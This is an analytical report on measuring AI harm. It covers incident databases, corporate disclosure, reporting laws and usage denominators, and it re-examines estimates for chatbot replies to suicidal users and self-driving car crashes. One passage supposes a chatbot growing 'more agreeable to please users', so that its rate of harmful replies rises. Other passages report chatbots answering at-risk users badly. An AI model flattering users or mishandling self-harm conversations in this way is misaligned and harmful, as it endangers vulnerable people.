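Help Net Security reports that incidents in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* peaked at 435 in a month at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 a month over the surrounding months. The monitor's total, which includes hazards, has kept rising. It was about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026, about 18,100 in early October and about 19,565 by early December. The December total was a third higher than in spring and reflected growth of roughly 33 entries a day since mid-September.

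Many of those entries don't describe harm. Of the nine dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards. Five of those six were reports of warnings, including one from a Swiss financial regulator about cyberattacks and one from Elon Musk about human extinction. More warnings about AI can therefore raise the combined total, so the total without hazards is a better measure of actual harm.

### What companies report

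Companies often know about failures that never reach the news. If they reported these failures consistently, databases would depend less on journalists, but the evidence from the United States is discouraging.

Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about important risks and events in public filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often AI incidents appear in those filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months.

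Filings described only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, specifically enough to identify them. For three more, the company mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. In 278 cases the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and in 22 they contained nothing related. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no mention they had missed.

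The few disclosed incidents mostly had large financial or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported a loss of about $478 million connected with its driverless-car company, Cruise. Companies that didn't disclose incidents didn't necessarily break any rule. US law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot reply hardly matters to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent.

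The study shows that filings are nearly useless as a second source for counting incidents, but it can't show how many incidents stay secret, because all 307 were already public. Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample from three databases, in which companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

General warnings in filings have multiplied, however. Among the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the share mentioning any harm from AI grew from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. These companies began disclosing a new type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of those disclosures came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. The timing suggests companies were mostly responding to ChatGPT's release and the attention that followed, so a count of their warnings would be a poor measure of harm.

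*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why companies are reluctant to say more. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. But a company that documents how its product hurt someone may have to give that document to the lawyers suing it. Confidential schemes avoid some of this problem, but the public cannot count the reports they collect. The non-profit MITRE launched one such scheme in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

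The number of reports from companies can also jump because of one company's scanning. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting system for online child sexual abuse material, received about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material it had gathered to train AI models.

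Those reports show that abuse images were in the training data, which is a serious problem in itself. They don't show that people were using AI to make over ten times as many such images. Measuring that would require counting only reports about AI-generated images, not those about images found in training data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents partly from company and NCMEC data, cautions that companies' criteria for detecting and reporting abuse may change over time.

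### What the reporting laws cover

Laws could make reporting more consistent. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from two to 15 days.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different bodies, and that the Act doesn't oblige anyone to combine or publish them. They also note that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

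California's SB 53 is narrower. It applies to a handful of leading AI developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. It doesn't require publication either. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define the main terms and could lead to federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over its details and advises governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have reporting systems.

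Even a good reporting law would disrupt the trend in incident counts at first. If companies had voluntarily reported one incident in ten and the law raised that to eight in ten, the count would rise eightfold even if harm did not increase. Analysts could compare later years with each other, but not with the years before the law.

### Estimating what is missing

One way to correct for changing media attention is to compare incidents with something else that attention affects. The OECD, for example, measures incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has been falling. This measure accounts for growing interest in AI, but the share could fall even while harm was increasing if newspapers printed many more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

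A better comparison would use a harm that is also measured reliably outside the database. Suppose a regulator's records showed that a certain kind of crash was as common as before, while entries about it in the AI Incident Database had risen by 40%. The extra entries would have to come from better reporting. If reporting had improved equally for every other harm, correcting for it would reduce the database's overall 55% rise between 2024 and 2025 to about 11% (1.55 / 1.4 ≈ 1.11).

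Another method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists developed it to count wild animals by marking some and seeing how many turned up in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply it to disease registers, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies of cancer, tuberculosis and HIV.

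If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ events, and m events are on both, the estimated total is

T = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 120 appear in both. The second database contains 120 of the first one's 300, or 40%. If its 400 incidents are also 40% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two databases together contain 580 different incidents, so 420 would be missing from both.

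This works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. The main AI databases both rely on news, so they tend to include the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones. If there were 200 famous incidents and 800 obscure ones, and each database included 90% of the famous ones and 5% of the obscure ones, each would list 220 incidents. The expected overlap would be 164 incidents, almost all of them famous. The formula would then give a total of 295, less than a third of the true number.

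Errors in matching have the opposite effect. If an analyst with the two lists of 300 and 400 recognised only 60 of the 120 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 2,000. Duplicates and composite entries make such errors likely.

A third list from a different kind of source would help show how much the first two depend on each other. Hospital records, insurance claims or mandatory reports might work if researchers could get access to them, but company filings contain too few identifiable incidents. For now, capture-recapture between news-based databases can at best suggest a minimum number of incidents.

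### When a stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue for trusting trends more than totals, which is sound only if databases miss the same share of events every year. The 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 could have happened without any increase in harm if the probability of an event being reported had risen from 20% to 31%. Because the pass rates of the six filters multiply, a small rise of about 8% in each, for example from 76% to 82%, would be enough. Nobody measures the pass rates closely enough to rule this out.

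The bias in these counts could be moving in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, which makes harm appear to rise with use. But as AI failures become routine, journalists may stop covering them. A lawyer citing a case invented by a chatbot once made international news, though now the story may not get beyond the legal press. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that underreporting is probably the stronger effect. If underreporting is also getting worse, the databases understate any growth in harm.

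A trend can mislead even if the share of each kind of harm that gets reported stays constant. Suppose a database always records 80% of fatal driverless-car crashes and 2% of biased loan refusals. In the first year there are 100 crashes and 1,000 refusals, which produce 100 entries. In the second year there are 50 crashes and 2,000 refusals, which produce 80. The count has fallen by a fifth, although the number of harmful events has almost doubled. This is another composition effect, and tracking each kind of harm separately avoids it.

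Better reporting can raise a database's count only until every event is recorded. If a database already recorded half of some kind of harm, better reporting could at most double the count, so a fivefold rise would have to be partly real. This limit helps show whether a rise is real for conspicuous events such as fatal crashes, but it is little use for harms that databases mostly miss, where the count could grow twentyfold or more through reporting alone.

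Researchers can make the bias more stable by keeping their protocol constant. They would search the same sources in every period, apply the same definition and run the same software over old and new articles. They would also allow the same amount of time for recording each year's incidents, for instance by counting only those recorded within 12 months of the harm. Going by the delays that Allmendinger and colleagues found, this limit would exclude more than a quarter of incidents, but it would apply equally to 2024 and 2025. Researchers would count the results of special searches, such as the one in Kosovo, separately.

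A fixed protocol controls only the last two filters, which determine whether the database picks up a report and whether the report is in scope. The earlier filters (detection, attribution, recording and disclosure) depend on victims, companies, courts and journalists. If more people suspect that software was behind a refused loan or a wrongful arrest, the count will rise even under a strict protocol.

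## Usage statistics as a measure of exposure

Even a complete list of incidents needs a denominator that counts the opportunities for the particular harm, including the many in which no harm occurs. For car crashes, the denominator might be miles driven, and for a chatbot's replies to suicidal users, it might be conversations about self-harm.

Total use of AI is often a poor measure of exposure to a particular hazard, such as bad medical advice from chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Allen (2026) reports for the Federal Reserve, in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) outside work grew by only 26% in the year to November 2025. If injuries from bad advice had risen by half over the same period,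 the injury rate would have risen by 19% per person using generative AI outside work but fallen by 25% per person asking chatbots about health.

### What each measure misses

Researchers could count people, conversations or several other things, and each suits some harms better than others.

| Denominator | A harm it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | How often they use it, and for what |
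| Conversations | Bad advice | Length, which can be one question or thousands of messages |
| Tokens processed | Faults in AI-written code | Whether anyone acts on the output |
| Agent runs | A botched task | Duration, which can be a minute or a night |
| Hours of unattended work | Mistakes that nobody is there to stop | What the agent is able to do in that time |
| Accounts and permissions granted | Unwanted payments or leaked email | Whether the agent ever uses them |

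Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Developers can count them precisely, but the total may rise for reasons unrelated to risk. A model that reasons at length before answering might use ten times as many tokens on the same question. Some kinds of work also use far more tokens than others. Allen thinks demand from a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the current investment in AI. The token total could rise sharply because programmers were using more AI, while the number of people asking for medical advice stayed the same.

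Measures of exposure can diverge widely for agents. Suppose 1,000 people let an agent handle their email for an hour a day. A year later, 1,500 people use it for two hours a day, and half of them have also connected a bank account. The number of users has grown by 50%, and the hours of unattended work have tripled. The time in which the agent could lose somebody's money has risen from zero to 1,500 hours a day.

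Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots act through the accounts users connect to them. Sign-ups show how quickly people are adopting these products, but they are a poor measure of exposure to harms such as mistaken purchases. Better measures would be the number of users who have connected a means of payment and the number of purchases the agents have attempted.

### How many people and businesses use AI

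ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, grew from 900 million weekly users in February to more than 1.2 billion in early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg for the December figure. More than 100 million people pay for it. OpenAI announced the new total at a briefing about personal agents, but it covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who have never run an agent.

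OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly user as anyone who sends at least one message in seven days. A person who asks for one recipe therefore counts as much as a person who talks to the chatbot for hours every night.

Narrower figures can better measure exposure to a particular harm. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, reports that 250 million people use ChatGPT's voice mode each week and that users make 1.5 billion images each week. For fake photographs, the number of images is a better denominator than the number of users, although most of those images are presumably harmless and people also make fakes with other programs.

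Companies also count users over different periods. Mengesha and colleagues report that Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. A monthly total includes people who visited only once, so comparing it with ChatGPT's weekly total would overstate Character.AI's relative size.

Several surveys measure AI use at work in the United States. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the answers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026) report what employees say about their own use. Ramp, a payments company, looks at what its customers buy, and Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares Ramp's results with those of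 other sources.

| Who counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US businesses in Ramp's sample that paid for AI that month | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |
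| Employed US adults who use generative AI for work | 45.2% | May 2026 | Nordqvist |
| US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |

Firm size explains much of the gap between the Census figure and the 78%. The Census figure counts every firm equally, so a two-person bakery has the same weight as a bank with 50,000 staff. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total but provide 56% of the jobs, and they are the most likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when it weights firms by number of employees.

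The Ramp figure covers only the 85,000 or so businesses in Ramp's own data, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of "all businesses". Businesses that choose a fairly new financial technology company may well be keener on AI than most.

A change in a survey's wording can also look like a change in exposure. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From November it asked about "any of its business functions", which would include drafting emails. Allen's figures imply that about 9.6% of businesses answered yes to the old question in September. In November, 17.3% answered yes to the new one. An analyst who overlooked the change would think exposure had grown by 80% in two months, and any harm rate per business using AI would appear to have fallen by almost half.

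The break can't be repaired with a single correction, because it affected industries differently. The rate jumped by 159% for manufacturers and 47% for professional services between the old series and the new one. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. Businesses must now say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), and nobody yet knows how many will answer differently because of the new wording.

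### Breadth, intensity and stakes

Exposure can grow because more people use AI (breadth), because they use it more (intensity), or because they trust it with more important things (stakes). Gallup's surveys suggest that, at work, intensity has recently grown faster than breadth. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives Gallup's figures for August 2025.

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Growth |
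|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% | 39% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | 60% |

Measuring exposure by the top row would miss most of the growth. This pattern may be new, though, because breadth and intensity grew at about the same rate in the survey that Allen uses. In the year to November 2025, the share of people using generative AI for work rose by 31%, and the share using it daily rose by 32%.

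Frequent AI use has jumped outside work as well as at work. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The figures come from polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. The series will be hard to extend because the scale stops at "5 or more days" from October, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

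Even daily use may not take up much time. Nordqvist reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all US working hours in May 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that surveyed executives in four countries averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Hours are also an imperfect measure, because an agent can work while its user is asleep, and surveys of people's time miss that work.

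ChatGPT users also do more with it as they get used to it. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. New users keep joining at the lower level, so the average across all users need not rise by 50% every six months. OpenAI also left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, which makes the typical user look more committed.

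What people use ChatGPT for has also changed. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer messages between June 2024 and June 2025, according to PPC Land. More recently, OpenAI found that multimedia, which includes making images, was the fastest-growing use. A total count of messages would hide both shifts, even though the rise in personal messages matters for emotional dependence and the rise in image-making matters for deepfakes.

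The stakes of AI use are the hardest to track. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the bureau has started asking firms about AI use in 15 business functions, including finance and human resources. The answers will show whether AI is spreading into sensitive departments, but not how much authority it has there. Gallup likewise puts an employee who asks AI for a synonym every day in the same category as one who lets an AI agent change customers' records every day. If people are giving AI more responsibility, exposure to serious harm could be growing much faster than these surveys suggest.

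### Incidents per ChatGPT user

The number of ChatGPT users is a tempting denominator because it is well known and has grown quickly. Mengesha and colleagues give figures of 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Interpolating linearly between these figures gives an average of 220 million for 2024 and 575 million for 2025, a 2.6-fold rise.

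Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose only 1.55-fold over the same period, so the number per million weekly users fell by about 40%, from 1.06 to 0.63.

The straight-line estimates are probably too low for 2025. ChatGPT passed 400 million weekly users in February, according to Fortune (2025), and reached 700 million by July, according to PPC Land. The estimates for those months are 350 million and 600 million. Including the two reported figures raises the 2025 average to about 630 million, and incidents per user fall by 46% instead of 40%.

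A better estimate of the number of users doesn't make the comparison much more useful, because most of the incidents have no known connection with ChatGPT. TechRound (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews reviewed the 346 incidents that the database then listed for 2025. ChatGPT was named in only 35 of them, and most had no named tool. Just over half (179) involved deepfakes. In one case, a woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. Neither she nor her daughter needed to use AI for this to happen, and the scammers may not have used ChatGPT.

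ChatGPT's growth also differs from that of chatbots in general. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US users of all chatbots rose about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025, from 34 million to 243 million, while ChatGPT's worldwide total rose sixfold. Their estimate depends heavily on web traffic and on the assumption that 18% of users are American, so the difference is uncertain. Using the growth in all chatbots instead of ChatGPT's would make the fall in incidents per user look larger.

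Incidents per unit of exposure fall only if exposure grew by more than 55%. Several reasonable measures of use grew by less, so using them as the denominator reverses the result. The table compares the same 1.55-fold rise in incidents with the growth in ChatGPT's users and in three of Allen's measures.

| Denominator | Growth in exposure | Incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's average weekly users, 2024 to 2025 | 2.61-fold | −40% |
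| Share of US businesses using AI, year to September 2025 | 1.68-fold | −8% |
| Share of US workers using generative AI at work, year to November 2025 | 1.31-fold | +18% |
| Share of US adults using it outside work, year to November 2025 | 1.26-fold | +23% |

The American measures don't fit a worldwide database well, and the years they cover don't quite match the calendar years of the incidents. But they are at least as relevant to a deepfake in Kosovo as the number of ChatGPT users is. Someone could use the top row to argue that AI was getting safer, or the bottom row to argue that it was getting less safe.

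Matching incidents with exposure would give a more useful answer. An analyst could count only the incidents that named ChatGPT, using the same method for both years, and divide each year's count by the number of ChatGPT messages that year. The 35 such incidents in 2025 might be enough to detect a large change. The analyst would still have to allow for changes in reporting, since journalists may be more likely to name ChatGPT as it becomes better known.

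### People exposed without using AI

Many people encounter AI because somebody else uses it on them. A lender's software scores their loan application, a shop's camera compares their face with a list of suspected thieves, or a fraudster copies their voice. Usage statistics leave out nearly all of these encounters. For example, a lender that screens 100,000 applicants with AI is counted as one business using AI, and the applicants are not counted.

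The right unit of exposure can be one that isn't obvious, such as the number of comparisons a face recognition system makes. Suppose a shopping centre scans 10,000 visitors a day and compares each face with 500 photographs. The system makes 5 million comparisons a day, each with a small chance of a false match. If the owner doubles the list to 1,000 photographs, the comparisons double too, and innocent visitors face more false matches even though the number of visitors is the same. Counting visitors would make the system look less safe per opportunity, although the chance of a false match in each comparison hasn't changed.

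Mengesha and colleagues could find only a weak denominator for fraud with cloned voices, the size of the population at risk. This figure is easy to obtain from a census but barely changes from year to year. The number of people fraudsters target would be more informative but is much harder to estimate.

The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. Suppose a country has 10 million adults and fraudsters call 100,000 of them with cloned voices. If 1% of those people pay, there are 1,000 victims. The next year the fraudsters call 300,000 people, but the public is warier and only 0.5% pay, so there are 1,500 victims. Victims per adult have risen by half, while victims per call have fallen by half. The rate per adult shows how worried an ordinary person should be, and the rate per call shows whether people are getting better at resisting the fraud.

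Researchers seldom measure this kind of exposure because the people affected have no account with the AI company and often don't know that AI was involved. Surveys could ask whether people have received a call with a cloned voice, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining such answers with census data. But fewer people will recognise cloned voices as the technology improves, so reported exposure could fall. If criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer may not know about the calls either.

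Lenders, employers and police forces can count their own decisions and searches, but they rarely have a reason to publish the totals. An outsider who learns of three wrongful arrests can't tell whether they came from 1,000 facial recognition searches or a million.

### What companies know and don't publish

AI companies hold much better data on exposure than any survey could provide. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count the messages, and one that runs an agent can record how long each task lasts, which accounts the agent may use and how often the user steps in. Companies often charge business customers by the token, so they have to count tokens too.

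OpenAI publishes more usage data than most AI companies. *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It shows what share of messages concern each topic and ranks countries by messages per person. To estimate the number of opportunities for harm from a topic's share, an analyst also needs the total number of messages.

OpenAI also excludes some of the use that matters most for risk. This dataset doesn't cover business accounts or Codex, its coding agent, although OpenAI has separate data on organisations. Its charts of ChatGPT's growth leave out users under 18, who feature in many of the best-known cases involving chatbots and self-harm. Its analysis of how people's habits change leaves out banned users, some of whom OpenAI may have banned for the misuse that an analyst would want to study. These choices are sensible for economic research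 or for protecting privacy, but they limit what the data can show about harm.

Companies also differ in what they disclose. OpenAI has estimated what share of its users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, while Google had published no such figure for Gemini as of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose in general, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, Help Net Security reports. One of the low-scoring areas was what happens after a model's release.

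Companies could publish usage trends without revealing how large their business is. OpenAI already shows the growth in ChatGPT's users in each region relative to July 2023, without giving the underlying numbers. Similar indexes for the hours agents run with access to payments, or for conversations with teenagers, would let outsiders work out whether related incidents were rising faster than usage.

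## Chatbots and self-driving cars: more harm in total, less per use

Public data are good enough to roughly compare harm with exposure for two kinds of harm: chatbots' replies to people who are thinking about suicide or self-harm, and crashes involving self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that both harms grew between 2024 and 2025, but that exposure grew faster, so the average conversation or mile became safer. The chatbot estimate depends almost entirely on one company's tests, and a change in reporting rules makes the self-driving estimate less reliable.

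### How the method works

The analyst starts by writing a monitoring question with four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT). In the chatbot case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst who chose teenagers as the subject, or deaths as the risk event, might get a different answer.

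Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source that measures the quantity directly, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined into an estimate |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains |

The method gives no estimate when experts can't agree, or when their range spans more than a factor of 100. Confidence in the result matches confidence in the weakest estimate used. Incident databases give only a minimum for harm. Mengesha and colleagues search them with a language model, which agreed with human raters about which incidents fit a question at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. They call this a sanity check because they had only three or four raters per topic.

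The directions of the two trends then determine the class:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted measures |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Receding: continue the strategy |

A fifth class, Unclassifiable, is for trends that are too uncertain or too flat to call.

Since all four estimates could be wrong, Mengesha and colleagues also calculate a weight for each class. The analyst gives every estimate an uncertainty factor, u. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half the estimate and double it. The model draws possible true values, X, from a log-normal distribution around the estimate, X̄:

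X = X̄ × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Z is a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution, so 95% of draws fall between −1.96 and 1.96. For each set of draws, the model subtracts the change in exposure, ln(E₂/E₁), from the change in harm, ln(H₂/H₁), to get the change in the harm rate. It treats any change smaller than 0.05 on this scale, or about 5%, as flat.

### Chatbots and self-harm

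No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate from several other sources. They multiplied their estimate of weekly US chatbot users by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Adding up the months gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

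To estimate how many went badly, they used OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT's default models. They put the share of undesired replies at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after an update to GPT-5).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with undesired replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
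| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The paper prints the last ratio as "3/1.7" when it should be 1.7/3, but its result of 0.55 is about right. Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the class is Mitigating.

Mengesha and colleagues give this class a weight of 58.6%, using uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The weight can be reproduced without a simulation. The factors give σ = 0.354 for each year's harm and 0.207 for each year's exposure. The logarithm of 0.56 is −0.588, and its standard deviation is

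√(2 × 0.354² + 2 × 0.207²) = 0.579

Under a normal distribution with these values, there is an 82.3% probability that the harm rate fell by more than the 5% band and a 13.5% probability that it rose by more than the band. Exposure almost certainly rose. To measure how clear the direction is, the method subtracts the smaller probability from the larger, which gives 69%. It divides this 69% between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to their probabilities, giving them 59% and 10%, and assigns the remaining 31% to Unclassifiable. The published weights are 58.6%, 9.8% and 31.6%, and rounding could explain the small differences.

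The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score. The model's own probability that the harm rate fell is more than 80%.

### Testing the chatbot result

This estimate calculates harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's rates of undesired replies, so the harm rate, which is harm divided by exposure, is just those rates averaged over the year. If the true number of conversations were twice the estimate in both years, the rates would still be 60% and 33%. The surveys and web traffic data behind the exposure estimate therefore provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots became safer.

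The model leaves out this connection by drawing harm and exposure independently. An error in exposure would carry over into harm and cancel out when harm is divided by exposure to get the rate. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, the uncertainty left for the rate is a factor of about 1.75, and the weight for Mitigating rises to about 80%. Correcting the mistake makes the result look stronger, but only if OpenAI's rates are that reliable.

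The error rates come from a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI warns that the rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. This wouldn't change the trend if the test exaggerated the real rates by the same factor in both years.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In OpenAI's automated test, 23% of replies from the August version of GPT-5 were undesired, compared with 9% from the October version. That is a fall of about 61%, close to OpenAI's estimate of a 65% fall in real use. But over the longer step from GPT-4o, the older default model, to the October version, clinicians found only 52% fewer undesired answers, while the rates that Mengesha and colleagues use imply 87% fewer. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77%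 of replies, so neither figure is precise.

Mengesha and colleagues also apply OpenAI's rates to every other company's chatbots. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so this assumption matters more for 2025. The table shows the results under two alternative scenarios, separately and combined. In the first, the clinicians' figure is right and the whole improvement arrived in August. In the second, the other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and didn't improve.

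| Assumption | Harm rate in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Undesired conversations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | −44% | 4 million |
| Improvement of 52% from August | 43% | −29% | 5.1 million |
| No improvement at other companies | 42% | −30% | 5.1 million |
| Both | 48% | −19% | 5.8 million |

With both changes and the original uncertainty factors, the weight for Mitigating drops to 19% and the weight for Unclassifiable rises to 71%. The harm rate still falls in every row, but this is because the assumptions don't include any chatbot getting worse. If a company's model became more agreeable to please users, its harm rate could have risen, and outsiders would have no figures to show it.

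Annual totals also hide a sharp fall in the second half of 2025. Under the published assumptions, about four-fifths of that year's undesired conversations took place before August. There were more than 600,000 in July but about 130,000 in December, when the rate was 8%. The monthly average for 2024 was 200,000. If the assumptions are right, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by December monthly harm had fallen below the 2024 average.

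### From a bad reply to an injury

An undesired reply is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. This could include both a reply that omits a crisis line and one that explains a method of suicide. Most undesired replies presumably don't lead to injury, and nobody knows how many do. If the update mainly fixed the milder failures, injuries per conversation may have fallen by much less than 44%.

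The people most at risk may also have had a different experience from the average user. Most of the well-known suicides that families have blamed on chatbots involve teenagers, who had often exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot. In a 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions (chatbots designed for personal conversation), and 12% used them for emotional support. In the estimate, a 15-year-old's conversation on one of those platforms counts the same as any other. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of companion platforms.

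Counting single conversations can also miss a danger that builds over weeks. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which carry context from earlier conversations into later ones so ChatGPT can recognise a pattern of harmful intent. A test of isolated conversations wouldn't detect the benefit of this change or the earlier failures that prompted it.

A more direct study would follow people who sought support from a chatbot and record how many later harmed themselves. It would need a comparison group, since people who talk about suicide are at higher risk whether or not they use a chatbot.

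### Self-driving cars

Crash reports are better evidence than anything available for chatbots. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and rate these figures as Tier 1. Most of the crashes damaged property without injuring anyone.

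The mileage is harder to establish. Companies don't have to tell the regulator how far their cars drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, and the agency's crash counts aren't adjusted for exposure. An industry association estimates that self-driving cars had driven a total of 70 million miles in the United States by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Mengesha and colleagues use these and earlier figures to estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024.

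For 2025, they extrapolated from Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, whose cars had covered about 170 million miles by December. Waymo had driven 49% of the industry's miles as of May 2025 and accounted for 68% of the crash reports. Dividing Waymo's miles by the first share gives an industry total of 347 million miles, and dividing by the second gives 250 million. They took the average, about 300 million, and subtracted the roughly 113 million miles from before 2025, which left 187 million for the year.

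On these figures, the crash rate fell by about 42%, from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to about 5.5 in 2025 (5.4 in the paper). Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a weight of 91%.

Neither share is ideal. The 49% predates much of Waymo's growth. The 68% is a share of crashes, which equals the share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often as everyone else's. Using each in turn gives quite different rates for 2025:

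| Waymo's share of all miles to date | Industry miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | −54% |
| Average of the two results | 187 million | 5.5 | −42% |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | −21% |

Uncertainty about mileage alone can't turn the fall in the crash rate into a rise. With 1,021 crashes in 2025, the rate per mile would have been higher than in 2024 only if the industry had driven less than about 108 million miles that year. For the total to be that low, Waymo's share of all miles to date would have to be about 77%. But other companies had already driven about 74 million miles by May 2025, so even if they had all stopped then, Waymo's share in December would have been about 70%.

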